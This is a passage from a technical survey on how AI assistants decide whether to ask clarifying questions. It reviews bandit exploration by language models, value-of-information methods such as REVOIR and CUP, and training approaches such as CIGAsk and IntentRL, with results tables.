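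Yet GDPT's regret in bandits with Gaussian noise was close to Thompson sampling's. A model can violate the conditions and still perform well, so good performance is not evidence that it samples from a posterior.

The tests do not measure how much the violations matter. Each one used 5,000 contexts or continuations, enough to detect a tiny but consistent difference, and a very small p-value means only that the difference is unlikely to be chance. Some of the altered contexts were also unlike anything in training. Training would almost never include 500 payouts in ascending order, and the replacement payouts were nearly twice as spread out as real ones. These changes would not affect an exact posterior sampler, but training may not have taught a small four-layer network how to handle such data.

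The martingale test also seems unfair to DPT′, because even a perfectly trained version could fail it. DPT′ learns what the best arm pays, so whenever it generates a pull, it generates the payout as if the chosen arm were the best. Suppose arm 1 is known to pay half the time, and arm 2 pays either 90 or 10 percent of the time, with equal probability. Each arm then has a 50 percent chance of being the best. When DPT′ picks arm 2, it generates a payout 90 percent of the time, so after one generated pull of either arm, its probability that arm 2 is best rises on average from 50 to 66 percent. GDPT does not have this flaw, so its failures on the test are stronger evidence.

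Passing both tests would not be a sign that an assistant works well. An exact posterior sampler passes them but never asks in the drinks problem. In the exact solution to that problem, the assistant asks with probability 1 at the start and 0 after the answer, which violates the martingale property for asking. The property is more useful for checking a model's beliefs about the goal. Checking AssistanceZero's predictions of the house this way could show whether the search overestimates how much it will learn by waiting.

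### Do general language models explore?

Unlike DPT, which is trained on bandits, a general language model is given the problem only as text in a prompt. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a description of a bandit and a history of their own pulls. In the main problem, the best of five arms gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. In more than 60 percent of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm early on and never returned to it.

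Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, listed each arm's average payout, and asked it to reason step by step. With that prompt, it matched Thompson sampling. Without the averages, it failed to explore well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that it may be hard to know how to summarize the history in more complicated problems. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also found that a direct instruction to explore helped a lot, while models that had to infer the need for exploration often settled on a poor arm early.

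Newer models still stopped exploring too soon in other kinds of search. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5 on three games with a limited number of queries. In one, the model looks for high rewards in a tree where some branches start well and then stall, while others start badly and end much higher. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58 percent of the maximum reward, while a simple program that chose partly at random reached 94 percent. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77 percent and the program 97 percent. Dividing the queries among several independent attempts improved the models' scores, although JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that this cannot help a player who already searches optimally.

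*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found a similar weakness. A language model choosing which of two other models to trust with arithmetic questions explored much less than UCB did.

The words in a prompt can matter more than the payouts. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. They changed only the names of the arms. The table shows regret in a version about choosing fields to farm, from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). The rank names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest".

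| Model | Random names | Correct rank names | Rank names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms had random names, Qwen and Gemini explored as well as UCB. When the best and worst names were swapped, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the arm called "Highest", though it paid the least. The swap misled Gemini much less. But in a harder version about recommending clothes, Gemini's regret rose to 0.56 when general knowledge about the names suggested the wrong arm. The models also explored more when payouts were negative than when they were positive, even though the differences between the arms were the same. Each result comes from only ten runs, and none of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026.

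Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from good decision-making. But a name like "Highest" is usually informative, so a Bayesian agent would reasonably try that arm first. The mistake is to be so sure of the name that no other arm seems worth trying even once. An assistant makes the same mistake if it serves tea without asking because the user's wording suggests tea, when the chance that the user wants tea is well below the 95 percent at which asking stops being worthwhile.

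Austin and colleagues partly corrected this by warning the models that names might be misleading and telling them to explore. These instructions usually reduced regret when the names were wrong but increased it when they were right. A fixed instruction cannot specify when checking the names is worth the lost payout.

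## Language models that calculate the value of a question

A designer can have a language model estimate the inputs to a value-of-information calculation and let ordinary code make the decision, instead of telling the model how much to explore. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, a system that does this to decide whether to answer a request or ask a question first. The hidden goal is the user's intention, written in plain language. Nobody can list every possible intention or message, so REVOIR considers only a handful of each.

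### How REVOIR decides

At each turn, REVOIR does the following:

1. A language model writes up to five interpretations of the request, keeping or replacing those from the previous turn.
2. The model rates each interpretation from 0 to 10 for how well it fits everything the user has said. Dividing by the total gives weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and these serve as the belief $b$.
3. The model writes one answer, $m_b$, that suits this belief, and rates it from 0 to 1 against each interpretation.
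4. The model proposes five questions. For each question it plays the user under each interpretation and writes one reply, which makes 25 replies.
5. After each imagined reply, the model updates the weights, writes a new answer and rates it in the same way.

The code then compares two numbers. The value of answering now is the weighted average rating, and the value of asking is the average rating after the imagined replies, less the cost $C$ of the question and reply:

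$$V_{\text{act}} = \sum_i w_i\, G(m_b, \theta_i) \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = \max_q \sum_n w_n \big[ V_{\text{act}}(b_{q,n}) - C_{q,n} \big]$$

Here $G$ is the rating and $b_{q,n}$ is the belief after the reply that a user with intention $\theta_n$ would give to question $q$. REVOIR asks only if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is higher. The cost depends on length. In the main tests, reading up to 100 words per message and writing up to 50 adds no cost, and a 120-word question has a cost of 0.2.

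One test question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The title could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a 1973 television version. If their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming only the 1947 actor has a value of 0.5. If asking which version the user means has a penalty of 0.1 and leads to a perfect answer, it has a value of 0.9, so REVOIR outputs the question. But an answer that lists all three actors might rate 0.95 under every interpretation, in which case REVOIR should give that answer immediately. REVOIR can find it only if the language model happens to generate it, because REVOIR evaluates a single answer for each belief.

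Hedging did very well in the tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed several possibilities without asking a question. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. The grading did not deduct points for length or for covering interpretations the user did not intend.

The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, which is 0.5 here. The value of naming the 1947 actor is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, minus a penalty for the correction, so answering first can score higher than asking. This estimate doesn't depend on how good the answer is. For the answer that lists all three actors, the same formula gives 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, although no answer can score above 1. This error may be part of why REVOIR favors answering first.

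*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version with a fixed list of goals and closed questions. It shows why the calculation should include the stakes. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct guess from 60 to 80 percent. The answer is worth 0.2 points in a game where guessing the right animal earns 1, and 2 points in a diagnosis task where naming the right disease earns 10. If asking loses 0.5 points, the assistant should ask only in the diagnosis task, but a rule of asking whenever confidence is below some threshold would treat the two tasks alike. Across four tasks and several penalties for asking, the calculation matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

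### Ambiguous questions and breakfasts

REVOIR's first test used questions with several valid readings and a simulated user who had one of them in mind. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. ReAct is a standard prompt that asks the model to write a brief thought before each action. The information-gain version of REVOIR uses the reduction in uncertainty instead of the answer's rating.

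| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | – | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Ask until the belief is concentrated | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
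| Model that knows the answer | 0 | 0.619 | – | – | – |

Here, REVOIR scored about the same as ReAct with half as many questions, but it used four times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). When the user could make corrections, REVOIR halved its questions, while ReAct asked more. With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also scored higher than every version of ReAct when the first answer was final. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer did not close the gap. Above the low reasoning setting, it asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

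REVOIR also performed well when 20 percent of the simulated user's replies were dismissive, such as "Just go with your best guess," even though its internal model of the user did not include such replies.

The second test was a household simulation in which a robot prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. To value a plan, the language model writes out the steps, predicts the final state of the kitchen and checks it against each possible preference. These are the results for people whose preferences the system had not seen:

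| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, belief over whole profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate belief for each preference | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with other people's profiles as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

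With separate beliefs, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking a tenth as many questions. With examples, it did better. But it still fell well short of a model that knew the preferences, and it stopped after about two questions even though the penalty for each was only 0.0005. Either the remaining questions were almost worthless or REVOIR underestimated their value. The results don't show which, but the way REVOIR plans could lead it to underestimate them.

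### Four drinks and two questions

REVOIR assumes that the assistant will act right after the next reply. This works in the original drinks problem, where one answer is enough to identify the right drink. Suppose instead that there are four equally likely drinks: tea or coffee, each with or without milk. One question reveals whether the right drink is tea or coffee, and another reveals whether it has milk. As before, the right drink earns 10, a wrong one loses 10 and each question loses 1. The assistant can also stop without serving a drink, which earns 0.

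Serving a drink immediately has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, so stopping, which is worth 0, is better than guessing. After one answer, two drinks remain, and serving either has an expected value of 0, the same as stopping. Asking only the first question is therefore worth 0 − 1 = −1, so an assistant that looks one question ahead stops, even though asking both questions has an expected value of 10 − 2 = 8.

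*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has value only if it changes the assistant's belief, what the assistant has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. The first answer about the drinks changes the value of a later action because it makes the second question worth asking. The one-step calculation omits this value because it doesn't count further questions as later actions.

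Partial credit can solve this problem for one-step planning. If a drink that is wrong in only one respect scores 0 instead of −10, serving after one answer is worth 5. The first question then scores 4, so the assistant asks it. A breakfast or an answer to a factual question can be partly right, so REVOIR's tests are easier for one-step planning than a task with a single irreversible action would be.

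Scoring questions by information gain also removes the trap, since each answer about the drinks provides one bit. But, as with the car's bonus, the assistant may keep asking after the answers stop being useful. With the largest word budgets in the Llama-3.1-8B test, the information-gain version asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553.

Looking two questions ahead in the same way would take much more computation. Each of the 25 imagined replies would lead to 25 more, and each of the resulting 625 would need new weights and a new answer.

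### Searching several questions ahead

The tree search in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, called CUP, avoids this expense by looking up replies in a table. CUP helps a user find a product or film among 300 candidates, each with known attributes such as brand or genre. The language model proposes multiple-choice questions about these attributes, and the search follows the consequences of each answer over several turns. Raising the number of simulations from 10 to 100 took only about 15 percent longer. The reward for each turn is

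$$\mathbf{1}[\text{accepted}] - 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{rejected}] - 0.1 + 0.2 \cdot \text{information gain}$$

If CUP measures information with natural logarithms, a question that splits the candidates evenly in two receives a bonus of 0.14. This exceeds the turn penalty of 0.1, so the question has a positive net value even if it never leads to a better recommendation. The distortion does little harm here, though, because all information about the item is relevant.

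CUP had to recommend an item by the fifth turn. With the Qwen3-4B model, it found the right item 82 to 90 percent of the time across four catalogues. A version that picked whichever question offered the most information on the next turn succeeded 65 to 77 percent of the time, and one that searched several turns ahead without an information measure succeeded 73 to 82 percent of the time. The one-step version also ignored the reward for success, so the gap between it and the full system doesn't isolate the effect of planning depth. No experiment has compared REVOIR's calculation with the same calculation extended to look two questions ahead.

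CUP would also fail on the four drinks, but for a different reason. A fixed rule makes it recommend something once two candidates remain, so it would ask one question and then guess between two drinks. The rule does less harm in a shop, where a customer who rejects one of the last two products has in effect chosen the other.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models perform over several turns without any explicit calculation in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. They used a POMDP to describe the problem and provide the measurements, but no program solves it. A simulated user starts with a vague request such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the actual goal is to buy a particular toy excavator. The model can ask questions for up to 15 turns before it commits to a task. After each turn, the researchers have the model rank 15 candidate tasks, including the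 true one, in a separate conversation.

| | REVOIR | CUP | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals considered | Up to 5 interpretations, rewritten each turn | 300 listed items | No explicit list |
| Predicted replies | One per goal, from a language model | Looked up from attributes | Not calculated |
| Planning depth | One question, then act | Several turns | Not specified |
| When it stops | No question beats answering | Confident, two items left, out of turns, or the search favours it | When the model decides |

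On average, the 14 prompted models ranked the right task first 22 percent of the time in shopping, 28 percent in professional work and 32 percent in computing tasks. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns in every area, and its uncertainty barely fell. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what the models can do.

Fifty people then took the assistant's role for five products and chose the right one 48 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the best model. When models read the people's conversations instead of their own, their median success rose from about 25 to 49.5 percent. The models could interpret good answers but had not asked the questions that produce them. However, people scored 0.64, below every model, on a combined measure that gives credit for ranking the right product near the top and deducts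 points for each turn.

### How far to trust the model's probabilities

All of these calculations start from a belief about what the user wants. In REVOIR, that belief is a set of ratings from a language model. If the ratings are wrong, the computed value will also be wrong, even though the code calculates it exactly.

In the original drinks problem, the assistant should ask if the likelier drink has a probability below 0.95, and overconfidence does much more harm than underconfidence. Suppose the model gives tea a probability of 0.97 when the true figure is 0.75. The assistant serves tea without asking and scores 5 points on average, instead of the 9 it would get by asking. If the model gives 0.75 when the true figure is 0.97, the assistant asks an unnecessary question and loses only 0.4 points on average. Underconfidence can lose at most the 1 point deducted for asking, but overconfidence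 can lose 9.

REVOIR's rating scale tends towards underconfidence. A rating of 5 means that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts an interpretation. If one interpretation gets a 10 and the other four get 5, it has a weight of only 10/30, or one third, however clear the user has been. Near-duplicates also distort the weights, because an interpretation that the model words in two ways counts twice. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to merge interpretations that one answer would satisfy.

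In the breakfast test, REVOIR's results depended heavily on how it represented its beliefs. With no examples to learn from and the same decision rule, it satisfied 33.0 percent of preferences when it weighed six complete profiles and 49.5 percent when it kept a separate probability for each of 16 preferences. The version with complete profiles did slightly worse than ReAct, which does not calculate the value of a question. The paper suggests that ratings of complete profiles may be poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes checking calibration at every turn of a conversation, since a model could be well calibrated at first and drift later.

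Dai and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities that five models gave to each candidate, and counted a model as confident if its uncertainty was below the median across all conversations. On professional tasks, GPT-5.4-mini was confident and wrong in 48 percent of conversations and confident and right in 12 percent, so when it was confident it was right about one time in five. The figures for the largest Qwen3.5 model were 17 and 24 percent. Larger models ranked the right task higher but were not consistently better calibrated. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on the shopping task, with rewards for ranking the right product highly, reduced the share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong from 53 to 19 percent.

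Better reasoning fixes part of the problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models can compute the correct answer exactly. When no exact formula exists, they still come close if they can run code. One of the tests uses invented classes of protein, with a fixed prior and known rules for how each class affects the evidence. An assistant has no such rules for its user, so even if it updates correctly, a wrong prior or a wrong model of the human can still mislead it.

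The predicted replies are another source of error. CUP assumes that a user's answer always matches the catalogue, and the experiment barely tested this assumption because its simulated user received the matching option along with each question. Real shoppers may describe a product differently, and CUP permanently removes every candidate that contradicts an answer. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of disagreeing with the catalogue, the right item remains after four questions only 81 percent of the time.

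*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could check the whole calculation. Each decision is an optimization problem with some facts missing, so a solver can compute how much each missing fact matters. Researchers could compare these figures with an assistant's own estimates to see whether it asks the wrong questions because it misjudges their value.

### When the true goal is missing

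A goal that is not on the list has a probability of zero. CUP's 300 items always include the right one, as do the fixed lists that Dong and colleagues use, so their success rates do not measure performance when the true goal is missing. A language model that writes its own list can easily omit the true goal. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) reports that the possible solutions a model generates are biased and may not match the true set.

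A missing goal can also lead an assistant to skip a useful question. Suppose the assistant lists only tea and coffee, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, but 20 percent of users in this situation want juice. The assistant expects 9.4 from serving tea and 9 from asking, so it serves tea. The true probability that the user wants tea is 0.776, so serving it earns only about 5.5 on average. Asking "What would you like?" would have earned 9, but none of the imagined users answers "juice", so the calculation leaves out the benefit of discovering that a user wants it. A longer list of questions would not help, because the assistant would score every question against the same two goals.

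REVOIR can recover from leaving the user's goal off its list, because it writes new interpretations at each turn. If the user says "No, I meant the stage musical", REVOIR adds that goal. But the user has to say something first. If all the listed interpretations lead to the same answer, asking has no estimated value, and if that answer is final, the mistake goes uncorrected. Filbry and colleagues also add and remove candidates after each answer in a game of Twenty Questions, which departs from strict Bayesian updating.

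An assistant could also reserve some probability for "something else". If it set aside 10 percent in the juice example, its probability for tea would fall to 0.87, below the 0.95 threshold, and it would ask. It is hard to choose a reserve large enough to affect the assistant's decisions without causing unnecessary questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead uses a prompt to warn the model that the secret in Twenty Questions may not be among the candidates. This may lead the model to ask broader questions, but it does not provide a probability that a value-of-information calculation could use.

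## Language models trained to ask questions

REVOIR and CUP calculate the value of a possible question at run time, while the user waits. A model could instead learn during training when asking helps, which would make this calculation unnecessary. But assistants are usually trained on people's preferences between single replies, which tends to teach them not to ask. A question helps the user only after they have answered it and the model has replied again, so someone judging a single reply never sees the benefit.

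In the drinks problem, ratings of the first reply alone would average 0 for serving tea and −1 for asking, which are the exact values with one step left. A model trained on such ratings would act as if every turn were the last and miss the 9 points that asking would earn.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how rarely models of that period checked what people meant. They took three collections of human conversations, covering emotional support, language teaching and charity donations, and had GPT-3.5 write the next message at each point where the expert spoke. Its messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person said. In two of the collections, it never asked for clarification.

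The evidence that preference training caused this is weaker. In one comparison on the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from about 20 percent of messages to 16 percent after preference training, though the margins of error overlapped, and acknowledgements rose. A different prompt raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions from 11 to 42 percent, well above the 28 percent for humans, but the model still often asked them at different points than people did.

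### Judging a reply by what follows

The obvious repair is to judge a question after the conversation has continued. An early system, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), simulated conversations and trained a model on questions that made a good final response more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed the preference labels themselves:

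1. Take a factual question with several accepted answers, and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Let every simulated user reply to every clarifying question, and have a second model answer them.
4. Score each option by the share of users who received the answer they expected. The direct answer wins ties.
5. Train the model to prefer the options with higher scores.

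In the earlier *Miracle on 34th Street* example, naming the 1947 actor satisfies one user in three. Asking which version the user means is better because it could satisfy all three.

The table shows how well the final answers matched the accepted ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The single-reply ratings came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. The models in the middle three rows always ask.

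| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitate example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then learn from single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then learn from future turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Free to ask or answer, future turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Looking one exchange ahead clearly improved the questions, but it taught the models little about when to ask. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask a question answered 44 percent of queries directly. Its choices matched human judgments of which queries were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices with the same rate of direct answers.

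The labels overstate the value of asking. Breaking ties in favour of the direct answer is only a slight penalty on asking, so a question wins if it helps even one more simulated user. Each accepted answer also counts as one user, however few people want it. If 97 percent of users want tea and 3 percent want coffee, each drink counts as one user, so asking appears to raise success from 50 to 100 percent, whereas the exact solution would be to serve tea immediately.

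The simulated users also have more information than real users would. With Llama 3, asking questions raised the score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on queries that had only one accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but a simulated user that has seen the answer can still give hints that a real person asking a factual question usually couldn't.

### Rewarding the outcome, with a limit on questions

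By 2026, researchers were training models through whole simulated conversations. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used requests for images. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a version of Qwen3-8B, asks questions and then writes a full description. Its reward is the share of the hidden details that the description contains:

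$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y)$$

Here $k$ is the number of hidden details, $y$ is the description, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if a judging model finds detail $i$ in $y$ and 0 otherwise.

The reward has no separate term for information, but it still favors useful questions. If one answer raises the expected share from 10 to 40 percent and the next raises it to 60, the gains add up to the full 50 points. An outcome reward can also credit a question that only becomes useful after a later one, as in the problem with four drinks, while a calculation that looks one question ahead cannot. Training compares 32 conversations about the same request, so questions about details the model could have guessed earn little credit.

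Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, plays the user. It sees the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. A "patient" user answers $k$ questions, one for each hidden detail. An "impatient" user stops earlier, after about two thirds of the questions on average, and the assistant cannot predict when.

| Share of hidden details recovered | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
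|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| $k$ questions, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

The trained models did little better than the untrained one when they couldn't ask questions, so almost all the improvement came from the conversation. Training with impatient users gave no advantage even when the test users were impatient too, with 65.9 percent recovered compared with 69.1 percent. This may be because the reward counted every detail equally, so asking about the most important ones first gained little.

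The models did not learn when to stop, because the training program fixed the number of questions. When they could choose the number, both asked fewer questions than there were hidden details and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average.

Letting the models choose whether to ask during training would not have solved this, because the reward has no penalty for asking. A limit on the number of questions only makes a model choose among them. To learn when no question is worth asking, the model needs a penalty for each one, so that it also compares asking with acting immediately.

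### Rewarding the outcome, with a price per question

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used such a penalty. A customer in a simulated shop asks something like "What size is that jacket?", and the assistant must work out which item they mean. Naming the right item earns 1, naming a wrong one loses 1, and asking a question loses 0.1. These are the rewards in the drinks problem divided by ten. The assistant sees a list of candidates and can ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand or price, which a scripted user always answers correctly.

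For each case, an oracle repeatedly asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates. The table shows how often each method asked exactly as many questions as the oracle needed. All the methods use Qwen2.5-7B, and the last three start from the model that imitates the oracle.

| Method | Average reward | Right number when two needed | Right number when three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
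| Imitate the oracle | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 65% | 34% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

Before training, the model asked questions in 52 percent of the clear cases, which needed none, and failed to ask in 74 percent of the ambiguous ones. It would have scored better by never asking. After training with every method, it asked in almost all the ambiguous cases and none of the clear ones. Deciding whether to ask was easy, though, because the list in a clear case contained only one item.

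Learning when to stop asking was harder. Models trained with GRPO and ArCHer, two standard reinforcement learning methods, often answered when they still needed to ask one more question. Answering with two candidates left is the same mistake as guessing in the drinks problem. GRPO gives a whole conversation one score and applies it to every word the model wrote, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation receive equal credit. By the end of one of the five GRPO training runs, the model had gone back to answering after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed more.

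Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, leaves the language model fixed. The model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a small trained chooser picks between them based on the number of candidates that remain. The chooser learned to keep asking while more than one candidate was left. This works well when a program can list the candidates and rule them out exactly, but most conversations have no such list.

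The imitation model does almost as well because its labels include questions whenever several candidates remain, unlike those of the transformers trained on bandits.

### Rewarding each question

A single score at the end of a conversation gives the model little guidance about which question helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that adds a reward for each question. The main test uses questions about financial tables. For example, a user asks for an operating loss figure without saying which year, and the table lists two.

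After each reply, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$, once with the user's reply $u_t$ in the conversation and once without it. The information reward is proportional to

$$\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far. If a reply raises the probability from 50 to 90 percent, the difference is 0.59, and multiplying by the weight of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.18. Unlike the entropy bonus for the self-driving car, this pays nothing for a reply that has no bearing on the answer.

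It can still misjudge the value of a reply. Raising the probability from 1 to 5 percent scores 0.48, more than twice as much, although the answer would still usually be wrong.

A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask, using labels that say whether each training query is ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one. It also receives a reward from 0 to 1 for how closely its final answer matches the correct one. GPT-4o plays a user who knows the intended meaning but must not reveal numbers, volunteer extra details or respond helpfully to vague questions.

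Without training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when a fixed prompt made it ask every time. With the ReAct prompt it scored 0.481, but it asked about clear queries more often than about ambiguous ones. The next table shows what each reward added, starting from a version trained to imitate example conversations.

| Reward in training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
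|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Final answer | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and information | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The final-answer reward alone hardly taught the model to ask questions, even though asking carried no penalty. The starting model never asked, so training had few questions to learn from. The information reward has the same limitation, because it can only reward questions that the model already asks. The ambiguity bonus got the model to ask often enough for the other rewards to improve its questions.

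CIGAsk only partly learns when not to ask. Only 16 percent of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, about three fifths of the conversations in which it asked a question began with a clear query. The result depends on the underlying model. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, the model asked clarifying questions about 81 percent of ambiguous queries and only 3 percent of clear ones.

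The bonus also depends only on whether the model asks at all, so it provides no reason to stop after the first question. It requires the ambiguity labels, which take work to collect, although *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) creates similar labels automatically from disagreements among several models.

IntentRL rewards questions without checking whether the answers help. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to question users before a "deep research" agent, which may browse for half an hour, starts writing a report. They removed details from 50 research tasks to make vague requests. The hidden intentions consist of those details plus preferences that they inferred from the criteria for grading the reports. A question $x$ normally earns

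$$2 \max_i \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(i)\big) + f(x)$$

where $\phi$ turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, $i$ ranges over the relevant hidden intentions, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the message contains a single question and lower otherwise. Repeated or irrelevant questions receive a penalty instead.

The simulated user uses the same kind of similarity score to reject repeated and irrelevant questions, and a language model answers the rest from the hidden list. In tests, 36 percent of IntentRL's questions matched a hidden intention, compared with 21 percent for the next-best method and 11 percent for OpenAI's built-in questions. Reports by OpenAI's research agent scored 36.6 for quality without questions, 40.3 with OpenAI's own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's.

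That comparison favours asking because the simulated user's preferences come partly from the grading criteria, so a good question can reveal some of those criteria. On another benchmark that describes real users and their preferences, the personalization score with the same agent rose from 5.29 to 6.10, but an earlier method, CollabLLM, reached 6.05.

IntentRL does not learn to stop asking questions either. It always asks them for nine turns, a limit Luo and colleagues chose because reports became worse at twelve. Its reward could not train it to stop, because each relevant new question earns more points whether or not the report improves.

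| Method | What earns reward | Price of asking | What it learns about stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Right answer after one exchange | Loses ties | Little |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Hidden details in the result | None, but a limit | Nothing; number fixed |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Right item | 0.1 per question | Often stops too early, except BACE |
| CIGAsk | Right answer, information, correct choice to ask | 0.3 if the query was clear | Whether to begin, from labels |
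| IntentRL | Similarity to hidden intentions | Only for poor questions | Nothing; nine turns |

### How far models fall short of a planner

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark that scores whole conversations. Each request has a list of possible meanings, such as several films called *Red Dust*, and a list of attributes that distinguish them. The model can word its questions freely, and the benchmark matches each question to an attribute. A conversation earns 1 if the model identifies the right meaning, minus penalties for the length of the model's messages and for events such as irrelevant questions or failing to commit to an answer. Regret is the difference between this reward and that of a reference planner, which knows the possible meanings and chooses directly among the attributes.

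The main test used factual questions and a cooperative simulated user. GPT-4.1 had the lowest regret, at 0.337, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.340. Gemini lost the smallest share of the planner's gain over answering immediately, but that share was still 56 percent. All the models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

Ta and colleagues do not divide the regret among the decisions that caused it, but the published averages allow a rough breakdown.

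| Model | Regret | Wrong meaning | Length | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

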